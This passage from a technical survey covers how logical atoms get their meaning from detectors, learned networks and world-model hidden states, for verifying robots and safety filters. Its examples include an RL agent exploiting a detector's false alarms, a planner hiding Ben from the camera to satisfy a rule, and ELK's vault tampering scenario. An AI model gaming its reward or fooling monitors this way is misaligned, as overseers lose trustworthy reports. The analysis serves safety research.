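That approach needs a list of the conditions. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address environments that are not on the list. They replace each transition probability with an interval, so the model covers many possible systems, and compute the worst case among them. They then collect some data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the new system lies within the intervals. The resulting guarantee has two parts, for example 90% confidence that the car reaches its goal in at least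 95% of runs. If the new environment differs too much, the confidence falls but the 95% does not change. In two simulated case studies, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones.

### A conformal margin around the kitchen

Conformal prediction can set the threshold for an atom defined by example pictures. It can also bound the errors in an estimated position without a model of how they arise. Suppose an engineer wants a wide version of person_in_kitchen from a system that estimates Ben's position, and can tolerate failure in 5% of runs.

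The engineer records 39 runs in which a precise tracking system also measures Ben's real position. The score of a run is the largest distance, at any step, between the estimated and the real position. If a 40th run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 40th among the 40 scores. The probability that it is at most the 38th smallest of the 39 recorded scores is therefore at least 38/40, or 95%. Suppose the 38th smallest recorded score is 0.45 m.

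The kitchen ends at x = 3, and the engineer sets person_possible to true whenever the estimate is x ≤ 3.45. In at least 95% of runs, this atom is true at every step when Ben is in the kitchen, so it is wide for the whole run. The worst-step score again keeps errors from adding up, this time over frames, even if the errors are not independent. For a rule that needs a narrow atom, the engineer would use x ≤ 2.55 instead.

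When the detector misses a person completely, there is no estimated position, so the error counts as infinite. If this happens in two or more of the 39 runs, the 38th smallest score is infinite. The margin then covers the whole flat, and the robot never enters the kitchen. This is inconvenient but justified, because the detector loses people too often to support a 5% failure rate.

The argument relies on the new run being exchangeable with the recorded ones. Kapoor and colleagues explain this as the runs coming from the same distribution, with their order making no difference. The assumption can fail if the recordings are all from daytime, and the bright and dark taxiways show how much lighting could matter. It can also fail if the family buys the armchair that hides Ben from the camera, or if the new margin changes the data, because a robot with a different rule takes different paths and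 sees the kitchen from other angles.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over runs. The margin could work in 99% of daytime runs but only 60% of night-time runs, if few enough runs happen at night. The 95% also applies to a single run, so over 20 independent runs the probability of at least one failure can be as high as 64%.

### Training on wrong labels

Labelling errors have a further effect when a robot learns its behaviour from a formula. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and receives a reward, here for satisfying a temporal formula. Cloete and colleagues trained robot arms and groups of drones this way, assuming a correct labelling function. Under that assumption, their method raised success rates in their hardest environment from almost zero to between 75% and 97%. Those figures would not carry over directly to a robot that uses a camera to decide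 which atoms are true.

One reason is that training rewards the agent when the computed atom is true, even if the label is wrong. Suppose the goal is F person_found. An agent that searches the flat finds someone within a minute 90% of the time. Another agent stands in front of a coat that the detector mistakes for a person in 1% of frames. If the errors are independent, the second agent's atom becomes true within a minute 99.8% of the time, so training would favour that agent. Under the polarity rule, false alarms are the dangerous error here because the atom occurs positively. Because the agent can learn where to find these errors, training makes them far more frequent than a test on ordinary frames would suggest.

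Wrong labels also corrupt the agent's memory of what it has done. For a task with several stages, the training software turns the formula into a state machine that moves forward as atoms become true, and the agent chooses actions based on the machine's current state. Reward machines, which attach rewards to the transitions, work similarly. If the task is to pick up a cup and then go to the hall, wrongly labelling "cup in gripper" as true once moves the machine to the second stage. A correct label later doesn't move it back, so the robot drives to the hall with an empty gripper.

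An agent can instead keep a probability for each state of the machine and update it with each observation. This makes a single false label less harmful, but repeated frames of the same coat still distort these probabilities, just as they distort a belief about a single atom.

Cloete and colleagues also reward the agent for getting closer to the next goal, using a rough measure of closeness. They add this reward in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, so a poor measure only slows learning. A wrong label, by contrast, changes which runs count as successes, and therefore the policy that training aims for.

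### What counts as an error

Every calculation in this section starts from error counts obtained by comparing a detector's output with reference labels. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023), written for automated driving, lists choices that determine what counts as a hit, a miss or a false alarm, including how people label the reference data, how closely a detected box must match the real object, the distance beyond which objects are ignored, and which objects the test excludes. In the nuScenes data, for example, annotators did not label objects more than 50 metres away, so the matrices contain no pedestrians beyond that distance.

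The reference labels are also a binding, so the error rate measures how often two bindings disagree. If the annotators counted a neighbour behind the glass door as "in the kitchen", a detector that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. Suppose the engineer labels a frame "person" whenever the motion sensor has fired in the last 30 seconds, and then tests the atom that uses this sensor. The confusion matrix shows no errors, the Markov chain gives the kitchen rule a probability of 1, and frames in which Ben sits reading without triggering the sensor count as correct detections of an empty kitchen.

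## When the meaning of an atom is learned from the formula

Labelling every frame is expensive, so some researchers train the network that computes the atoms from a formula and a set of recordings. Each recording has one label, which records whether the formula held. Training adjusts the network until the formula's truth values match these labels. Researchers call such systems neuro-symbolic because a neural network supplies truth values to a fixed piece of logic. The truth values can match every label even when the atoms have the wrong meanings.

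### Pedestrians and red lights

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a car that learns from dashcam pictures, each paired with the correct action. The car's rule is

(pedestrian ∨ red_light) ↔ stop.

For each picture, the network outputs a probability for each atom, and the logic turns these into a probability of stopping. If red_light has probability 0.9 and pedestrian 0.2, and the two are independent, the car stops with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. When the correct action is to stop, training raises this probability, and it can do so by raising the probability of either atom. The rule is symmetric in the two atoms, so nothing in the data indicates which one is correct.

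One network that fits the data perfectly sets red_light to true for both pedestrians and red lights, and never sets pedestrian to true. The error has no effect until someone uses the atoms in another rule. For example, if a rule lets an ambulance drive on in an emergency when no pedestrian is on the road, an ambulance using this network would be allowed to drive on even when there is one.

| On the road | Atoms as intended | Atoms as learned | Normal rule, both versions | Emergency, as intended | Emergency, as learned |
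|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | pedestrian | red_light | stop | stop | **go** |
| red light | red_light | red_light | stop | go | go |
| both | both | red_light | stop | stop | **go** |
| neither | none | none | go | go | go |

Collecting more pictures would not help, because the two versions give the same answer under the normal rule for every possible picture. Marconato and colleagues show more generally that if a rule gives the same answer for different sets of atoms, and the network is flexible enough, even unlimited data cannot determine the intended meanings.

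The network's explanations are wrong too. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its log records a red light as the reason. This error is harmless if the rule never changes and all that matters is that the car stops when it should.

### Counting the renamings

Marconato and colleagues call such an error a reasoning shortcut. For formulas over time, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, define it as a renaming of the atoms, α: P → P, that differs from the identity and keeps the formula in agreement with the data. If φ is the formula and w a trace, then

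φ(α(w)) = φ(w)

for every trace in the data, where α(w) is the trace after renaming. A renaming may give two atoms the same name.

Suppose there are two atoms, a and b, and exactly one is true at each step. There are four possible renamings. The trace ab, where a is true first and b second, satisfies both F a ∧ F b ("visit a and b") and F(a ∧ F b) ("visit a, then b"), so a renaming that makes either formula false on this trace is not a shortcut for that formula.

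| Renaming | ab becomes | F a ∧ F b | F(a ∧ F b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the intended meanings) | ab | true | true |
| swap a and b | ba | true | false |
| call both a | aa | false | false |
| call both b | bb | false | false |

Swapping a and b also works for F a ∧ F b on every other trace, because the formula doesn't depend on their order, so it has one shortcut, while F(a ∧ F b) has none. With a third atom c for "anything else", there are 27 renamings, but still only the intended meanings and the swap work for F a ∧ F b, and only the intended meanings work for F(a ∧ F b).

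Ruling out swaps is not always enough to fix the meaning of each atom. The formula "b comes after a, or c after b, or a after c" changes truth value on some trace when any two atoms are swapped, but renaming a to b, b to c and c to a leaves it unchanged. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts to both swap and rotation symmetries in the constraints from which a network learns.

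A network that processes a whole picture at once has more ways to go wrong, since it can replace any set of true atoms with any other set. Under the driving rule, three sets lead to "stop" (pedestrian, red light, or both) and one leads to "go". The network can map each "stop" set to any of the three without changing the action, which gives 3³ = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. In general, an answer that M sets lead to multiplies the number of maps by M^M, which is ten billion when M = 10.

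### Neural Reward Machines

Umili and colleagues study agents that are given their task as a formula but not what its atoms look like. One agent moves around a grid with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell, and receives a picture at each step. Its task is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. The training software tracks the agent's progress with a reward machine built from the formula. Because a network only estimates which atom is true in each picture, the software keeps a probability for each of the machine's states.

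Suppose the task is only F door. If the network gives "door" a probability of 0.3 for the first picture and 0.5 for the second, the machine has reached its goal by the second step with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the real reward arrives at the second step, training lowers the 0.3 and raises the 0.5. Meanwhile, the agent uses the same rewards to learn how to move.

This works poorly if the only reward comes at the end. In the three-item task, a failed attempt would then give no information about the atoms, and a success would show only that the last picture contained a pickaxe, lava or a door. Umili and colleagues therefore increase the reward as the machine gets closer to its goal. These rewards show when the agent has found something new, but not which item it was.

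Umili and colleagues call a shortcut unremovable if it remains even when the data contain every possible trace. No program can test every trace, because traces can be arbitrarily long. Their algorithm for finding these shortcuts starts with all renamings and all one-step traces. It discards any renaming that changes the machine's output, then lengthens the traces by one step and tests the remaining renamings. It stops lengthening a trace when further steps cannot reveal a difference, such as when both the original and the renamed trace have reached states that the machine can never leave. This took 0.6 seconds on average for the simpler group of tasks, compared with 435 seconds for checking every renaming by brute force.

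Five atoms (the four items and "empty cell") have 5⁵ = 3,125 renamings. Including the intended meanings, an average of 27.3 worked for tasks made of visits and sequences, and an average of 6 worked for tasks that also prohibited some items. In the three-item task, for example, the items can exchange names in 3! = 6 ways, and the gem and the empty cell, which the formula does not mention, can each take either of their two names. This gives 6 × 4 = 24 renamings that work, only four of which name all three items correctly.

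Umili and colleagues call these numbers relatively low, while Marconato and colleagues, who include Umili, call them extremely high. The numbers are a small share of 3,125, but a single shortcut is enough to mislead a network, so whether the count is above one matters more than the share.

The agents still collected almost as much reward as agents that knew what the atoms meant from the start. Swapping "pickaxe" and "gem" does no harm in a task that requires both in any order, but it becomes a problem when the next task is to fetch the gem and avoid the pickaxe.

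### High accuracy on the formula, low accuracy on the atoms

Marconato and colleagues list many benchmarks in which networks learned shortcuts, but they consider it difficult to gauge how often this happens in real applications. Controlled experiments can measure how much a network's accuracy on the formula can differ from its accuracy on the atoms. In *Time to Reason*, Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sequences of pictures of handwritten digits or clothes. The only training label was whether a sequence satisfied a formula built from patterns such as G(a → F b). They then used labels withheld from training to check how many individual pictures the networks had classified correctly.

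The table compares three ways of computing with truth values between 0 and 1. When two statements are joined by "and", product logic multiplies their values, Gödel logic takes the smaller one, and Łukasiewicz logic adds them and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. Each cell gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly, then the percentage of sequences.

| Kinds of picture | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
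|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 94.9 / 96.6 |
| 4 | 97.7 / 98.9 | 62.2 / 90.0 | 64.0 / 90.6 |
| 6 | 93.3 / 97.0 | 32.1 / 88.6 | 49.2 / 89.3 |
| 8 | 89.2 / 96.0 | 19.9 / 86.2 | 37.6 / 87.7 |

With eight kinds of picture, the Gödel version classified 86% of the sequences correctly but only 20% of the pictures, where guessing would get 12.5%. Someone who saw only the sequence accuracy might consider its atoms usable. Part of the gap may come from unbalanced data, since a network can score well on the sequences by giving the more common answer.

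Andreoni and colleagues attribute the failure to the training signal. Under Gödel logic, only one picture in each sequence affects the result, so only that picture produces a correction, and training often gets stuck. Under product logic, nearly every picture contributes. The Gödel networks were probably not following a consistent renaming, because that would have brought sequence accuracy close to 100%. The product results suggest that these formulas were asymmetric enough to determine most of the atoms' meanings.

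Testing on new data is a weak check for shortcuts. *DeepDFA* (2026) trains on sequences of up to five pictures and tests on sequences of 10 and 15 pictures that were not in the training data. This tests whether the network recognises digits in general and can handle longer sequences. But an unremovable shortcut gives the correct verdict on traces of every length, so a network that had learned one could still get every verdict right.

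### Remedies

Every remedy tries to reduce the number of shortcuts, ideally to zero. Marconato and colleagues prove that if there are no shortcuts of the kind counted above, and the logic layer meets a technical condition that the usual probabilistic layers satisfy, any network that fits the answers perfectly also has the right atoms. The guarantee doesn't apply to a network that got stuck during training before reaching a perfect fit.

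**Labels for the atoms** are the most direct remedy. If a network has only exchanged "gem" and "pickaxe", one correctly labelled picture of each reveals the swap, and an engineer can rename the outputs without retraining. If the network has merged the two, renaming cannot separate them. In the worst case, someone has to label every combination of atoms, since a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and get the others wrong. Twenty atoms have more than a million combinations. Labelling removed all shortcuts in tests with digits and simple shapes, but not in the driving task.

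A variant that takes less work labels only a few typical pictures for each atom and classifies new pictures by their similarity to these. If pictures of different things form separate clusters, this provably leaves no more shortcuts than full labelling does. Large pretrained models could supply labels with little human effort, but they add errors.

**Training on several tasks at once** is like joining their formulas with "and". Adding F(a ∧ F b) to F a ∧ F b rules out swapping a and b. Choosing tasks that rule out every misreading takes care, as an arithmetic example from Marconato and colleagues shows. A network sees pictures of a 4 and a 5, labelled with their sum, 9, and pictures of a 3 and a 2, labelled 5. It could misread the four digits as 3, 6, 1 and 4 and still get both sums right. Also labelling each pair with whether the first digit is larger rules out this misreading, but not 3,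 6, 4 and 1.

Marconato and colleagues recommend adding the product instead, and mistakenly state that only the correct reading then remains. Swapping the readings of 4 and 5, and of 2 and 3, leaves every sum and product unchanged, because neither depends on order. Using sum, product and comparison together does leave only the correct reading.

In reinforcement learning, varied tasks can provide the asymmetry without anyone designing it. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on 10,000 formulas. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing a task, −1 for making it impossible, and 0 otherwise. A renaming of the atoms could go undetected only if it fit the rewards for all 10,000 formulas.

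In a grid world, the network learned the atoms within the first 5% of training. On new formulas with longer sequences and something to avoid, the agent's average reward was 0.77, compared with 0.75 for an agent that was given the atoms. In a second world, where the agent moves freely among coloured zones, the network identified more than 95% of the atoms correctly. Both agents failed at the avoidance tasks there, so wrong atoms can't have been the main cause of the failure. All the atoms in these tests concerned the agent's position, and exactly one was true at a time, so the tests were simpler than a kitchen with a person in it would be.

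Adding a constraint can be an easy way to break a symmetry. If the driving rule also states that red and green lights never appear together, a network that reports red_light for a pedestrian violates the rule in every picture with a pedestrian and a green light. This works only if the constraint is true and the data include such pictures. It isn't possible for addition, whose rules are fixed.

**Reconstruction** adds a second network trained to redraw the picture from the atoms. It prevents mergers, because a single atom for both pedestrians and red lights does not specify which one to draw. It cannot prevent swaps, because the second network can learn to draw a pedestrian whenever red_light is true. Redrawing a digit is easy, but redrawing a street scene usually requires someone to outline the objects first.

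**Restricting the network** can also remove shortcuts. Suppose the task is to tell whether two handwritten bits differ. A network that processes both bits at once has 15 shortcuts. A network that has to read each bit separately has only one, which is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) reports significantly fewer shortcuts on digit tasks when each output of the network corresponds to exactly one atom. Reading objects separately is harder in a dashcam picture because software first has to find them.

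**Ensembles** leave the shortcuts in place but show which atoms they affect. The bears method trains several networks on the same answers, with a penalty for learning the same meanings. For the driving rule, one network might report every pedestrian as a red light, while another reports every red light as a pedestrian. When a pedestrian is on the road, the pedestrian and red-light atoms then each have an average probability of 0.5, which indicates that the rule does not determine their meanings. The networks agree about green lights, so that atom keeps a high probability. An engineer can then focus labelling on pedestrians and red lights. Five to ten networks were enough in tests, though each has to be trained. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

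### Proofs that use a learned network as an atom

Some verification tools accept a trained network as the definition of an atom. An engineer can then ask whether a vehicle satisfies G(pedestrian → stop), with "pedestrian" defined by a network from another supplier. The tool translates both the network and the controller into logic and searches for a counterexample.

Suppose the ambulance's controller always stops when pedestrian is true. The property then holds whatever the network does, so the tool returns a proof. With the network from the table, pedestrian is never true, and in an emergency the ambulance drives at the people on the road. The supplier could truthfully report that the network made no mistakes on the task it was trained for.

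The renamings determine which proofs remain valid. Suppose the network learned its atoms from a formula φ, and the engineer wants to prove another formula, ψ. If the network renames atoms by α, the tool proves that ψ(α(w)) is true for every trace w the system can produce, but the engineer needs ψ(w). The two are equivalent if α preserves ψ as well as φ. For example, a network that learned its atoms from F gem ∧ F pickaxe may have swapped the two. A proof of G ¬(gem ∨ pickaxe) still holds for the real gem and pickaxe, but a proof of G ¬gem may be about the pickaxe. Similarly, the ambulance's network can support a proof about "a pedestrian or a red light", but not one about pedestrians alone.

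An engineer can check this before training by listing the renamings that preserve φ and testing each one on ψ. If a renaming changes ψ, the atoms it renames need labels or another task. The list covers only networks that rename atoms the same way everywhere. A network that swaps gems and pickaxes only in bright rooms also gives the right answer for F gem ∧ F pickaxe, as long as the lighting stays the same throughout each recording.

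## Binding atoms to the hidden variables of a learned world model

The ambulance's network at least had an output called "pedestrian". A learned world model may have no named outputs at all. It consists of an encoder E, which turns an observation o (usually camera pictures) into a list of numbers z, and a transition function f, which predicts the next list from the current one and the robot's action a:

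z = E(o), z′ = f(z, a).

Training adjusts f, and often E too, until the predictions match recorded data. A robot can then try out a plan without moving, by applying f repeatedly. The list z is the model's hidden, or latent, state. To check the kitchen rule against the model's predictions, someone first has to build a labelling function that maps these lists to atoms.

### Safety specifications over a world model

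Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of sufficiently risky AI systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee. It would consist of a world model, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They consider tests insufficient, and point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. They include a world model because many requirements concern outcomes. For example, whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on what happens afterwards.

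The proposal requires a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification, in enough detail to express the specification. Ideally, people should also be able to understand the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3.

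They rank specifications from 0 to 7. At level 4, the top of the specification is logic, and neural networks below it represent "learned bindings of certain human concepts to real physical states". The kitchen rule with a trained person detector is at this level. At level 5, people have audited every part.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such bindings are hard to get right. People disagree about borderline cases of "harm". A developer could instead require that an AI never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box model. A measurable proxy may match people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises for the proxy (Goodhart's law).

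They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these explicit. The guarantee can also account for model errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 600, this lower bound is about 55%.

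Neither answer fully covers a learned binding. The assumption that a network's output means "person" is recorded only in the network's weights, where nobody can read it. Someone also has to estimate ε, which is difficult if the labels used share the binding's mistakes.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a symbolic abstraction alongside the predictive model, so that verification can work on the symbols. It cites methods that measure the error of such abstractions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't establish that a world model is safe to use.

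### A classifier on hidden states

To attach an atom to hidden states, engineers usually label recorded moments as safe or unsafe, encode each one as a hidden state z, and train a small classifier ℓ to make ℓ(z) positive for safe moments and negative for unsafe ones. The atom "failure" is true when ℓ(z) < 0. If ℓ is a weighted sum of the entries of z plus a constant, it is called a linear probe.

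*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the failure at run time with an example picture, and counts hidden states that are similar enough to it as failures. This resembles the distance-based atoms of Kapoor and colleagues.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used a classifier of this kind to stop a robot arm from spilling sweets. Their system is a safety filter, a program that checks each proposed action and overrides it if necessary. Detecting a spill is too late, so the filter also needs to detect when a spill has become unavoidable. It computes

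V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a))},

which is the worst safety score along the best future the model can predict. If V(z) is negative, every sequence of actions leads to failure, according to the model. In a simulated task where the robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones, ℓ reported a failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen over. V became negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

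For the real robot, they recorded 1,300 runs with an open bag of Skittles: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which a person made the arm pick up the bag without spilling, and 150 in which sweets fell out. They labelled the pictures by hand for visible failures. Each hidden state had 256 × 384 = 98,304 entries, which came from a pretrained image network. The filter let an action through if V for the predicted next state was above 0.3, and otherwise replaced it with the action it rated safest.

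They tested the filter on two controllers that had learned from human demonstrations. The weak one had learned to lift the bag by its closed end from demonstrations in which the opening was sealed. Without the filter, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and in three of those it lost a single Skittle. The strong controller spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

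To test the filter outside its training data, Nakamura and colleagues replayed a movement known to cause a spill. The filter prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth on the table, though it had been trained only on red bags on a wooden table. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the Classic bag, it started to intervene before the spill but could not stop it. They suspect that the image network recognised the new bags as similar, but the transition function predicted their movement wrongly. If so, the filter can fail even when the atom is correct, because the atom is applied to wrongly predicted states.

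Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a world model that, outside its training data, predicted that the robot would jump from the failure region to a safe place. Their filter therefore treats unfamiliar hidden states as unsafe, and detects them by how much several predictors disagree. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare each predicted hidden state with the one inferred from the next observation. They use recent errors to estimate how far off the prediction could be, and take the lowest V in that range.

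Both remedies need the error to show up in the hidden state, so neither helps when the relevant fact never gets into that state.

### Facts missing from the hidden state

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72°C, and an infrared camera supplied the labels. A filter whose world model received both colour and infrared images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. A filter with colour images alone failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

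Accuracy, the usual test of a probe, would have given little warning. A linear probe on the hidden states from colour pictures was right 87% of the time, but most moments were safe, and its balanced accuracy was only 63%. Kim and colleagues recommend estimating the share of uncertainty about the label that the hidden state removes, which was 22% for colour pictures and 80% for infrared.

They then trained a world model that received only colour pictures but had to predict infrared ones as well. A probe could recover no more about the temperature from the hidden state than before (15%), but the new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, earlier than the infrared filter and at more varied temperatures. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan lowers the risk, even though it could not determine how hot the wax was. That is enough to make a robot act cautiously, but a monitor reporting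 "the wax is too hot" would still be unreliable.

The encoder sometimes drops a fact that is present in the images. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove that no probe can distinguish two situations with the same hidden state.

In their test, a planner steers a ball through a maze with a block in it. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The block was clearly visible in the pictures, but a filter on the planner's hidden state separated none of the 600 pairs, and in 116 of them it approved the push in both scenes.

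The filter still had a valid statistical guarantee. Mootz and colleagues had used conformal prediction to set its threshold so that it would accept at most 2% of dangerous pushes, and it accepted 1.8%. But most dangerous pushes ended at a wall, and the filter accepted 15.3% of the pushes that were dangerous because of the block. The guarantee was for an atom that combined both kinds of collision, so it gave little assurance about "the ball hits the block".

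Adding the safety labels to the world model's training barely helped, and the filter then separated only 10% of the pairs. A separate encoder trained only on the safety labels separated 86% and accepted 2.9% of the pushes that were dangerous because of the block. With this encoder, the planner reached 72% of its goals, compared with 39% when the filter used the planner's own hidden state, although slightly more runs ended at a wall.

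A separate encoder needs a real observation, which limits its use for temporal formulas. It can check the next action, but it can't supply the atom's value ten steps into a predicted future unless someone also trains a transition function for it.

### The kitchen camera behind a shopping bag

Suppose a world model of Ben's flat receives the kitchen camera's pictures and the signal from a motion sensor in the hall, and predicts both. An engineer takes 10,000 recorded moments, labels them by running a person detector on the kitchen pictures, and trains a linear probe

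p(z) = σ(w · z + b),

where w and b are learned and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The atom person_in_kitchen is true when p(z) ≥ 0.5.

The hidden state may contain two quantities that fit these labels. One tracks where Ben is, which helps predict when the hall sensor will fire. The other tracks whether the current picture shows a person, which helps predict the next picture. A location probe uses the first quantity, and a picture probe uses the second. The two probes agree until Ben, who is cooking, puts a shopping bag in front of the camera.

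| Step | Event | Ben in the kitchen | Camera label | Location probe | Picture probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ben cooks in view of the camera | yes | true | true | true |
| 1 | the bag covers the lens | yes | false | true | **false** |
| 2 | Ben keeps cooking | yes | false | true | **false** |
| 3 | Ben walks into the hall and the sensor fires | no | false | false | false |

With the picture probe, the kitchen rule lets the robot in at step 1.

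The probe the engineer gets depends on the labels. Suppose something covered the lens in 100 of the 10,000 moments, and Ben was in the kitchen in 60 of those. The detector labelled all 100 "nobody there". The picture probe matches every label, while the location probe disagrees with 60, so training favours the picture probe. If the engineer deletes the 100 moments, the two probes fit equally well. If the engineer instead labelled those moments using a second camera, whose pictures the world model never receives, training would favour the location probe.

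The hidden variables may also not contain Ben's location. The world model in the Skittles experiment predicted from its last three steps, so a model like that would have no information about Ben three steps after the bag covered the lens. The engineer could then add an atom for "the camera's view is blocked" and have the rule treat a blocked view as "unknown", which keeps the robot out.

Planning makes the picture probe more dangerous. Suppose the robot has to fetch a plate from the kitchen while Ben is cooking, and a planner searches for the fastest plan whose predicted hidden states satisfy the formula. The robot could wait twenty minutes for Ben to leave, or it could push the bag in front of the camera and drive in, which takes one minute and also satisfies the formula. The planner would choose the second plan because it is faster, even if it has no representation of deception.

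### Translating the model or imitating the labeller

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies the same problem with a more capable system. Its imaginary SmartVault is a building that uses sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. A learned predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search program picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some forecasts might look good because the actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

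If the predictor correctly forecasts the picture after tampering, its hidden state must somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues would like to train a reporter, a network that reads this hidden state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply answers for simple cases in which they are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would fit those answers:

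- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault.
- The **human simulator** takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

They give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, and differ when the tampering is good enough to fool people. If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces them. The picture probe is a crude human simulator with a person detector in place of the human, and like a reasoning shortcut, it gets the training answers right for the wrong reason.

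Christiano and colleagues try several ways to collect better training data, and find a case where each could fail:

- One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and supply the correct answers. This penalises a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter that imitated the best reasoning a human could do from the video would pass, and would still miss tricks that no human could understand.
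- AI assistants could help people to understand more. The predictor might still learn things that people and their assistants could not discover with a similar amount of computing.
- People could adopt the predictor's own model of the world and answer questions with it. That model might have no variable for "diamond".

These counterexamples show only that each method could fail. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, because they fear a method that works on today's systems might fail on more capable ones with little warning. In the examples, both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. A real neural network is messier, but they argue that a good method should at least work in this simple case. They conclude that better data is not enough and that training also needs some built-in preference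 for the direct translator.

A second camera would probably solve the problem for a household robot. Christiano and colleagues agree that independent sensors help, but they don't want safety to depend on having more sensors than a capable planner can get around.

### Whose variables an atom refers to

Christiano and colleagues consider only questions with a plain answer, like where the diamond is. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asks which things in the world such questions refer to. People care about things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are hidden variables in their own models of the world, inferred from what they see and hear. They also care about the actual values of these variables. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago wants the friend to be happy, and would not be satisfied with merely believing it.

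A variable in a person's model may not correspond to anything. Wentworth gives the example of a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts people's models will inherit their errors and predict badly, while an AI with a better model may have no variable for what people care about. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. The problem is to determine which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model. For an atom, this means determining which labelling function over hidden states is right, and what would make it right.

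People's reactions can't settle which hidden variable an atom should refer to. For example, an AI might show someone pictures from possible worlds and ask for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures show news of a genocide, but doesn't notice the genocide in worlds where nobody reports it. The AI may conclude that the person mainly wants to keep genocides out of the news. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) adds that even a perfect model of human judgement would only select options that look good to people.

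Wentworth's post also offers a partial reply. The concept "tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and studying one tree gives information about others. Even an alien with a very different model could find the pattern, because it helps with prediction. If this holds for many concepts, a good predictor will have the same concepts as people, and binding an atom means finding a variable already in its model.

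By this argument, "person" should be easier to bind than "kitchen". A model that predicts pictures of a flat almost has to represent people, because they change the scene by opening doors and turning on the stove. Whether the kitchen ends at x = 3 or x = 4 matters to a householder worried about hot fat, but knowing it barely helps the model predict the next picture.

In a review below the post, a reader replies instead that people learn, so their values cannot depend on one fixed, detailed model. The reader suggests keeping a coarse model fixed and giving every more detailed hypothesis a map ι from its states to the coarse ones. An atom defined by L on the coarse model then has the value L(ι(s)) in any detailed state s. The map must send every move in the detailed model to a permitted move in the coarse one.

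This condition would rule out the picture probe. If the coarse model says that people leave the kitchen only through the hall, where the sensor registers them, then Ben can't leave the kitchen at step 1 while the hall sensor is silent. But the condition would not rule out a probe that tracked a dog following Ben everywhere. It also provides no method for finding ι in a network whose hidden state has 98,304 numbers.

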